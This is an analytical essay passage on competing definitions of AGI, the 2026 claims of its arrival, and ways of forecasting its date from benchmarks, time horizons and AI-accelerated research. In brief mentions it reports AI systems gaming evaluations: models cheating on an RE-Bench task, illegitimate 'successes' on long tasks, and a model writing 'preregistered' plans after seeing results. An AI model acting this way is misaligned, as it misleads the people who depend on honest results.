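Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, objects to using humans as the standard for general intelligence. In the paper that quotes Nilsson, LeCun, Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence is specialised for the tasks that mattered to our survival. People find walking easy and chess hard because evolution prepared them for walking. Magnus Carlsen is brilliant at chess compared with other people, but an ordinary computer program easily beats him. They say we feel general only because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

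Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have replied that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

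Critics are right that human intelligence can't solve every possible problem, but this doesn't undermine AGI as most people define it. "General" in AGI refers to the range of tasks that people can do, which is far wider than a chess engine's. The word is used similarly in "general hospital", which treats only people but covers more conditions than an eye clinic. Most possible problems outside the human range have no pattern that any system could learn, so failing at them doesn't show that human intelligence is narrow.

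Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to outperform people at any important task people do and can also do useful tasks that people can't. They criticise OpenAI's definition of AGI because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks, and say that definitions based on learning have a clear measure, which is how quickly a system adapts. But someone would still have to decide which tasks are important and test a system on a fair sample of them, so their definition has much the same problem.

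*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics can't adequately model the kind of system that would produce it. That argument might rule out an exact copy of a human mind. But under a definition based on tasks, a machine needs only good enough results, and language models already get those on many tasks without an exact model of the brain.

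### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Brockman told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era". He said people might look back on the model as the one that marked AGI's creation (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). When someone asked whether this was a formal declaration of AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

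OpenAI did not formally claim to have reached AGI in its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes. Days earlier, Altman had reportedly dismissed AGI as a poorly defined term that was at best irrelevant marketing.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September, credited Astra and promised 400,000 more GPUs, the chips these models run on. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that on the same day OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

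Huang didn't define AGI in the post. He had also claimed in March that AGI had arrived, but the podcaster Lex Fridman had defined it for him, unusually, as an AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang added that the company wouldn't have to stay that valuable, according to Fortune (2026). He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero, R&D World reports.

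Nvidia profits from demand for AI chips, so a check that doesn't rely on Huang's word would be useful. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) describes one based on real interest rates, which economists say should reflect any expectation among investors that AI will produce explosive growth. But this would measure what investors expect AI to do to the economy, not whether a system matches people at cognitive tasks.

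*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published on 10 September by the AGI Society, a research association, compares Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. It points out that no test is generally accepted and that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified one. The proposals include Nilsson's employment test and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. For some tests, such as Turing's, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models.

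Astra's available results varied widely. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, but the AutomationBench score leaves much room for improvement on a kind of task that matters for OpenAI's own definition of AGI.

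People who had worked on AGI for decades also disagreed with one another. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas still dates AGI to the first large language models, because a system that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. That range makes those models broad but doesn't show that they performed as well as people.

Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn better from less reading. That standard is higher than human level. Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself. This alone wouldn't count against it, but he also thought it lacked a creative spark.

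### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus replied that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, and pointed to a list of ten tasks. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), Marcus thought Astra could do only one or two of them.

The tasks come from a bet that Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They describe it in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide.

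| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write engaging biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description |
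| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level discoveries; translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Developers may adapt a system to each task with reasonable resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, but ten entirely separate systems wouldn't count. Both men agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

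The list has two advantages over the claims it answers: Marcus and Brundage published it before the models existed, and they come from opposite sides of the debate. But it demands too much to serve as a minimum standard. A system that did everything on the list except write prize-winning books and screenplays and make Nobel-level discoveries would score seven and fail, although almost everyone alive would fail at those three too. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Forrester similarly complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence.

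Passing would therefore be good evidence of AGI, but a system could fail and still be AGI. Marcus's count of one or two is his own assessment, not a ruling by the judges. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video game task, but they don't show whether it knows when to laugh at a film.

### Proofs of famous problems

Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The AGI Society reports that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and that Astra then formalised and verified it. Later in the autumn, Levent Alpöge produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

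These proofs are evidence of great depth. Many of the world's best mathematicians had failed to solve either problem, and the models had no existing solution to copy. The proofs also refute the strong form of the "stochastic parrot" objection, that language models only recombine their training data and so must fail on new problems.

Mathematical achievements are much weaker evidence of breadth. An achievement that would imply many other abilities in a person, such as passing a professional exam, needn't imply them in a machine. This is especially true in mathematics, where training can rely on checkable answers. A language model is far broader than a calculator, but the evidence for that comes from its work outside mathematics.

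The proofs also complicate the three tiers in the *Nature* argument. Among people, someone who makes a revolutionary discovery can nearly always do the easier things too, so each tier implies the ones below it. But a model can reach part of the superhuman tier and still be unreliable at practical reasoning in the expert tier. The AGI Society adds that achievements by several systems don't add up to one general system. The model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem wasn't Astra, so the proof can't establish that Astra is AGI. Alpöge contributed to the other proof, so it is evidence about a person working with a model.

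### Jagged AGI

Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tested the breadth of Claude Fable 5.2 by giving it difficult jobs in unrelated fields. In the newsletter One Useful Thing, Mollick judges the model by the definition of AGI that covers only computer work and concludes that it is "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI".

In the clearest success, Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. There were apparently no public instructions. Fable read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the colours and read the knob, and wrote six games that worked at the first attempt.

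Mollick also told the model to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of Mollick's time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties for the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan, but stopped at a demonstration, partly because the model assumed it could easily create infrastructure that didn't exist yet. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the model could run the business.

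Fable showed poor judgement on other tasks. Asked to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, it first produced an accurate but joyless website with tests. When Mollick asked for something beautiful, it made a children's game about ringing bells. After more feedback, it built a site covering all 35 major works on the syllabus, a job Mollick thought would have taken people months.

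It also wrote a research paper estimating that new company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17% when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. Mollick judged the research design better than most second-year doctoral students would manage. But the paper ran to 182 pages because the model added a new analysis for every criticism and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked it to preregister the study by publicly committing to the methods in advance, but it kept the plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

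Fable could usually fix such problems within minutes once Mollick had pointed them out, but it didn't notice them itself. It therefore falls short of expert level on its own, though it may reach that level in many fields with an expert supervising. These are one person's trials, and no human experts did the same jobs for comparison. Still, Fable made a serious attempt at jobs involving unfamiliar hardware, business, literature and social science, which is strong evidence that it is general-purpose.

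### Verdicts by definition

More capable models may not end the disagreement. Aguilera Briones compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as those in politics and art. These concepts stay in dispute because they combine a description with a value judgement. The table applies the main definitions to the best public models of December 2026. Where a definition has no pass mark, the verdict is a matter of judgement.

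| Definition of AGI or general intelligence | Met? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An open-ended range of tasks, at any level (Agüera y Arcas) | Yes, for years | Users can pose almost any intellectual task in words |
| Breadth with enough depth, as in an individual person (Chen and colleagues) | Arguably yes | Strong results in many fields, though less so in practical reasoning |
| At least as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks (Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI") | In dispute | No agreed list of tasks or pass mark |
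| As good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer (Mollick) | Almost | Poor judgement about its own work |
| At least eight of ten set tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Not yet | Marcus credited Astra with one or two, and the judges haven't ruled |
| Highly autonomous and better than people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | No | Failures on freelance projects and employers' tasks |
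| The versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Probably not | Weak long-term memory |
| Able to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently (ARC Prize Foundation) | Not shown | Quick learning in short games, but not in skills that take months of practice |
| Able to learn to exceed people at anything important (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Not shown | No agreed sample of important tasks |
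| Reward across all computable environments (Legg and Hutter) | No verdict possible | Nobody can compute the score, and it has no human threshold |

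## How a measured gap becomes a date

Under most of these definitions AGI has not clearly arrived, and people who want to know when it will often start from a measured gap and the speed at which it is closing. Whether this produces a meaningful date depends on the measure, which needs four properties:

- Equal steps on its scale mean something. If going from 80 to 90 is much harder than going from 40 to 50, past speed is a poor guide to future speed.
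- It has a threshold, tied to a definition of AGI, at which the gap counts as closed.
- It has a trend, from enough models over a long enough period to extend into the future.
- There is evidence that it tracks the target, so that a system above the threshold would probably meet the definition too.

No existing measure has all four.

| Measure | Equal steps | Threshold for AGI | Trend | Tracks the target |
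|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional exams | No | No, only for a licence | Ended by saturation | Poorly |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score | No | Yes, 100% | Two models | Untested |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Yes, by construction | None, since people are not on the scale | Several years | On benchmarks |
| ARC-AGI-3 | No, because of the squaring | Passing is necessary but not sufficient | Nine months, now near the maximum | In short games |
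| METR's time horizon | Yes, in doublings | Disputed | Since 2019 | In software, with a gap factor |
| Remote Labor Index | No | None, since 100% would leave out much work | About a year, with changing budgets | In freelance projects |
| Success rates at OpenAI | Yes, once converted to horizons | Disputed | Seven months | In AI research |

The time horizon comes closest to a measure that can be extrapolated to a date. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Witkin, who quotes this in *Against the METR graph*, disagrees and thinks the time horizon shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers.

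### Why 57% is not 57% of the way

GPT-5 has an AGI score of 57%, but using that score to estimate when AI will reach 100% also requires choosing a starting date. If the first 57% took from 1956, when AI became a field of research, until GPT-5's release in 2025, the rest would take another 52 years at the same rate. Counting from GPT-2's release in 2019, it would take about five.

A rate of progress is a better basis for a date. GPT-4 scored 27% in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 57% in August 2025, a gain of 30 points in 29 months. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take 42 months, until early 2029. This assumes that all points are equally hard to gain, but 23 of the 43 belong to the three abilities that didn't improve at all between the two models: storing memories, retrieving them and speed. If that continued, they would never reach full marks. But one good technique for lasting memory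 might add ten points at once.

Scores on a single benchmark pose a different problem because, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains, they follow an S-curve. They climb fastest when a model's capability is close to the test's difficulty and flatten out near 100%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, such as WeirdML, going from 50% to 60% takes about 5 ECI points, while going from 85% to 95% takes about 15. The AI Futures Project puts current progress at 15 ECI points a year. At that rate, a gain of ten percentage points would take four months in the middle of the scale and a year near the top.

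Experienced forecasters also misjudge how quickly a gap will close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, was originally 72%. The median prediction was 88%, and the actual result was 81%. Some forecasters had argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the curve. But if the curve levels off near 100%, it is steepest around 50%, and 72% was already past that point.

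### From a time horizon to a number of months

Going from one hour to two and going from eight hours to 16 are both one doubling, and on the trend so far they should take about equally long. The time remaining until a system reaches some target is then

months = doubling time × log₂(gap factor × target horizon ÷ current horizon)

The logarithm counts the doublings that remain. Leaving out the gap factor is the same as setting it to 1.

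Suppose the target is a working month, or 167 hours. Second Thoughts justifies choosing a month by saying that most jobs don't require much planning further ahead than that. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours in early 2026. Reaching 167 hours takes another 3.4 doublings (167 ÷ 16 is about 10.4), or about 14 months at four months per doubling and 24 months at seven. That puts the date in 2027 or early 2028. A gap factor of 33, which Naam calculated for OpenAI, adds five doublings, or another 20 or 35 months, and moves the date to around the start of 2029 or 2031.

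This last step mixes two success rates, because 16 hours is a 50% horizon and Naam's factor compares 80% horizons. Dividing a benchmark horizon by the matching gap factor gives the horizon in actual work, so anyone with an estimate of that horizon can put it straight into the formula and drop the gap factor.

The table does this with the latest estimates, keeping the target at 167 hours. The doubling times come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and cover the periods since 2024, 2023 and 2019.

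| Current horizon | Doublings left | Months at 89 days | Months at 131 days | Months at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, 50%: 16 hours (early 2026) | 3.4 | 10 | 15 | 22 |
| Benchmark, Todd's estimate: about 35 hours (late 2026) | 2.3 | 7 | 10 | 15 |
| Work at OpenAI, 50%: 2.2 hours (October 2026) | 6.2 | 18 | 27 | 40 |
| Work at OpenAI, 80%: 16 minutes (October 2026) | 9.3 | 27 | 40 | 60 |
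| Work at Google, 80%: 9 minutes (autumn 2026) | 10.1 | 30 | 44 | 65 |

These dates for the same target range from around the start of 2027 to spring 2032, and slower growth would put it later still. The estimated 80% horizon at OpenAI grew only from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October, a doubling time of about 23 months. At that pace nine doublings would take 18 years, but the two horizon estimates are too rough to treat this as a forecast.

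### Which inputs matter most

Errors in the current horizon have a limited effect on the forecast date, because the date depends on the horizon's logarithm. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests other reasonable ways of fitting the success curve, which lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, a difference of three quarters of a doubling, or three months at four months per doubling. Even that model's confidence interval, from 5 to 66 hours, covers only 3.7 doublings, or 15 months.

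An error in the doubling time, by contrast, is multiplied by the number of doublings that remain. Assuming a doubling time of seven months instead of four adds about ten months to the forecast if 3.4 doublings remain, and about 25 months if 8.4 remain. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, but the estimate varies by more than that depending on which period is used to measure the trend. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two of the forecasters cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 and the other to 4.5.

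The target is the least certain input, because a working month is a convenient figure that isn't part of any definition of AGI. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated what horizon on METR's tasks would correspond to a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 working months and Lifland's was ten working years, a difference of 6.3 doublings, or more than two years if each doubling takes four months. Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

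The ten-year figure is long partly because it allows for the gap between benchmarks and work. For actual tasks, timed with the best people doing them, the requirement was six months by the same reasoning. The ten-year figure therefore already includes a factor of 20 for this gap, and multiplying it by 33 as well would count the gap twice.

### Where the extrapolation can go wrong

METR has a good reason for fitting an exponential trend. It reports that an exponential curve fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. It also considered a logistic curve, which levels off, but the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where it levels off. The data so far therefore can't rule out a later slowdown.

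*METR Time Horizons* expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of spending on computation. This is presumably because developers can multiply a small budget quickly, but a large one can grow only as fast as total spending. Evidence from inside Anthropic is more favourable to continued growth. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR spent August to October at the company and saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months, though METR had little confidence in this conclusion.

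Part of the trend could also be an artefact. METR's estimates of task length are noisy, and 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of the true length. The tasks that look longest are therefore likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, which exaggerates the newest models' horizons. One rough correction lowers them by about 30%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) adds that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate.

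A constant gap factor only delays the date, and Naam acknowledges that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings. If the factor grows, the date depends on the slower trend of the horizon in actual work. At 50% success, the horizon at OpenAI doubled about every five months, compared with every 4.3 months on METR's tasks since 2023. At those rates, the gap factor would double roughly every two and a half years, which is a modest slowdown. At 80% success, the factor would grow much faster, though harder assignments may account for some of that growth.

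A long horizon in software may also reveal little about general ability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that models can complete very large software engineering projects when the result is easy to check. Models may therefore reach a month-long horizon early for work of that kind. Witkin points to METR's own list of what its tasks lack or rarely include: other people to coordinate or compete with, limits on resources, and severe penalties for mistakes. Many jobs consist largely of dealing with these things.

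If the horizon in a field is a thousand times shorter than in software, it is about one minute when the software horizon is 16 hours. Reaching a horizon of one working month then takes ten more doublings in that field than in software. If doublings come every four months, the extra ten add 40 months. If the field's horizon doubles only once a year, going from one minute to a working month takes more than 13 years.

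The remaining assumption is that growth will be no faster than exponential. In one version of Lifland and Jurkovic's model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If 8.4 doublings remain and the first takes four months, that version puts the target 24 months away. The target would be 34 months away if the doubling time stayed constant, and 49 if each doubling took 10% longer than the one before. Lifland gave shrinking and constant doubling times a 45% chance each.

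If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, and the horizon becomes infinite. An infinite horizon can make sense, because a system that could do any task a person can, however long, would have no finite horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic also argue that for people, the step from one-month to two-month projects is smaller than the step from one-day to two-day projects. But they note that AI systems have so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning, so the same may not be true of AI. AI that speeds up AI research could also shorten the doubling time.

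### A clearer threshold, but a weaker measurement

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer a measure called coding uplift because they have doubts about the target horizon. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the software engineers at an AI company. Their target is the "automated coder", the point at which the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It is easier to guess the uplift this target implies than the time horizon it implies.

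An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the simple version of their model uses the excess over 1 and assumes that it grows exponentially. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and a target uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

The weak point in this calculation is the estimate of today's uplift. Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound is 1.04, from a METR study whose results METR considered too low. From there, the excess over 1 would take 44 months to grow from 0.04 to 19. A survey of Anthropic employees in April gave an average uplift of 4, which would reduce that to 13 months. Infobae reports that METR considered similar informal polls at Anthropic very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's speed-up isn't the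 whole company's. Both timelines end at automated coding, so a forecast of AGI would need further steps.

### Benchmarks plus gaps

Extrapolating a horizon accounts for everything the benchmark leaves out with one gap factor or one very long target. Lifland and Jurkovic's other method, "benchmarks and gaps", lists the missing abilities and estimates how long each will take to achieve. Lifland gives this method significantly more weight for that reason.

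It begins by estimating when AI will saturate RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It drops two of the seven tasks because models could succeed at one by luck and cheated at the other. It counts a score of 1.5 as saturation, which it takes to be about the level of the best human. The best AI score as of April 2025 was roughly 0.6. A fitted S-curve with a ceiling of around 2 reaches 1.5 in 2026, and moving the ceiling by 0.25 moves that date by about half a year. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median of 13 forecasters for *When will a score of 1.5 be first reached in RE-Bench* (2025) was 31 March 2027.

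Next they asked what an AI at that level still could not do. The table gives their median estimates, and those of forecasters from the company FutureSearch, in months of progress at 2024's pace.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
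| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they hadn't thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

The last step converts these months into calendar time, allowing for faster research as AI improves, and subtracts a little because companies have better models than they have released.

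Adding the gaps makes sense only because Lifland and Jurkovic define each milestone as the previous one plus a new difficulty. The third, for example, is still a month-long project in a large codebase, but with no tests and only a vague description of the goal. Each gap is therefore only the extra time needed to handle the new difficulty. Lifland assumed that a system able to handle huge coding projects would already have closed 50% to 90% of the feedback gap.

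The sums in the table only approximate the medians of the totals. All the estimates have long upper tails, so if the gaps were independent, the median total would be higher than the sum of the medians. Lifland and Jurkovic assume instead that the gaps tend to be large or small together, which brings the median total closer to the sum of the medians but makes very long and very short totals more likely.

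The method lets people see where they disagree. FutureSearch's estimate for working without feedback is six times Jurkovic's. Its forecasters noted that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts did so 3.4 times, and most work offers no such score. Jurkovic thought that training on easily checked tasks might carry over to other work. Nobody had much data on this, and in December 2025 the forecasters added a disclaimer that the whole forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Only the estimates for long tasks and for cost are based on much of a measured trend.

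### The slowest ability

Closing the gaps in that table would get AI only as far as automated coding. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, interviewed experts about the obstacles to AI that could automate most cognitive work. Its *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* discusses tasks whose results are hard to check, tasks that take people a long time, complex environments, reliability, adaptability and original insight. AISI mostly interviewed people who think scaling up language models will be enough, so sceptics would probably add to the list.

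AISI concludes that further advances are necessary on all these fronts. If so, the date of AGI is the date of whichever comes last:

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, T₆)

If five of the problems are solved next year and the sixth in 2040, AGI arrives in 2040, however fast average progress is before then. Similarly, OpenAI expects the research tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time.

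Progress on AISI's list has already been uneven. Most of its experts considered the lack of original scientific insight a major shortcoming, and models have since proved famous open problems. AISI expected models to complete month-long software tasks by 2030, based on task length doubling every seven months, a rate that now looks slow. Models have improved less at work that is hard to check. A forecast should therefore follow the ability that is improving most slowly, but that ability often has no usable trend. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing memories, so their scores can't be extrapolated to a date.

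AISI suggests watching for signs instead. A model might win an essay prize judged by humans, or methods that let a model adjust its own parameters might move from laboratory demonstrations into everyday use. Such signs can't be extrapolated either, but they would show that a gap with no trend had begun to close.

Uncertainty makes it even harder to meet the requirement that a system have every ability. Suppose each of the six problems has an 80% chance of being solved by a certain year. The chance that all six are solved by then is 0.8⁶, or 26%, if they are independent, and 80% if they depend entirely on the same underlying progress.

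Several gaps could close together. Reliability and the ability to complete long tasks are closely linked. In Ord's model, an agent that makes fatal errors a tenth as often has a horizon ten times as long. Continual learning would make a system more adaptable and would probably also help it in complex environments, where much of the difficulty is learning how things work. The strong correlations between benchmarks also suggest that gaps could close together, though only for the abilities that benchmarks already test.

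How far the rule of the slowest ability applies also depends on the definition of AGI. It applies in full to Hendrycks and colleagues' score, which has to reach 100%, and to the ARC Prize Foundation's definition, which covers any skill a human can acquire. OpenAI's definition requires only "most" economically valuable work, so one ability could stay at zero without delaying AGI, as long as most of that work didn't depend on it.

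## Whether AI research by AI can close the gap

How soon the remaining gaps close depends on how fast research moves, and AI now does a growing share of that research. Some people therefore argue that the date of AGI depends less on a system's average breadth than on its skill at AI research. Most of that work consists of writing code, running experiments and analysing the results, which are among the tasks AI systems do best. If these systems speed up research, every remaining gap should close sooner, even in tasks they can't do themselves, such as remembering a client or loading a dishwasher. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI.

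Anthropic's own figures support the claim that AI is good at this work. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its software. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. But ability is uneven within AI research too. OpenAI's agents are far better at monitoring a training run than at launching one, and METR's staff found little use for the evaluations that models designed.

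### What a faster pace does to a date

Suppose the remaining progress would take four years at the old pace. If all of it goes twice as fast, it takes two years. If only half of the work speeds up and the two halves have to follow one another, it takes three: two years for the unchanged half and one for the other. In general, the time needed is

T × (1 − f + f / s)

where T is the time at the old pace, f is the share of the work that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share goes. This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when they improve only part of it.

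| Share of the work that speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 years | 0.4 years |
| 80% | 2.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

If half of the work stays slow, even an infinite speed-up of the other half saves only two years. The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out this weakness in the AI 2027 scenario, though it accepts that the scenario contains the best-researched argument for early dates. If the two halves instead run in parallel and each takes four years, speeding up only one saves no time, because AGI still has to wait for the other.

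### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of an actual speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing and staffing, and Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its research.

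METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' benchmark scores into a single scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

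METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, tentatively about 80%, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly helps them with their research and makes few contributions entirely on its own. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR's conclusion: AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. However, METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

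Outsiders can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, in an explanation that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. That reason is plausible, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement because it can't see the removed evidence.

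Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the mid-July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

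### How firm the doubling is

The 1.9 estimate depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Lorica notes that other methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Four years of progress at the old pace would take 3.6 years if progress were 1.1 times as fast, 2.9 years if it were 1.4 times as fast, and 1.4 years if it were 2.9 times as fast. The 1.4 estimate may be better for an industry-wide forecast, unless Anthropic is most likely to build AGI first.

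Much of the acceleration also comes from models that nobody outside the company can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, whose training finished between July and October. Before METR added the newest models, the estimate was about 1.7. Looking only at public models, a sceptic could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos arrived, and otherwise continued at the same pace. The release of the newer models will show whether they are as far ahead as their internal scores suggest.

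A more basic limitation for AGI forecasts is that the index covers well-specified tasks whose answers are easy to check. AI systems struggle most with vague assignments, judging their own work and learning a job over several months. A company could double its rate of progress on benchmarks without improving any faster at these. METR accepts that the index may exaggerate the acceleration for this reason, and adds that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would make the later growth look faster. It also says the index could understate the acceleration, because it has at times grown more slowly than the models' effect on actual work.

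### What employees say about their own speed

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. In informal polls in October, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. Staff had reported roughly half that for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

There are good reasons to distrust such figures. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes an experiment that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers. They listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each one. The developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but people may still be poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier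 Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

The meaning of "four times as productive", the average in Anthropic's April survey, is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict test: the company would have to be equally willing to keep its AI or trade it for technical staff who each did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. According to the essay, Anthropic's models were very unlikely to be that useful.

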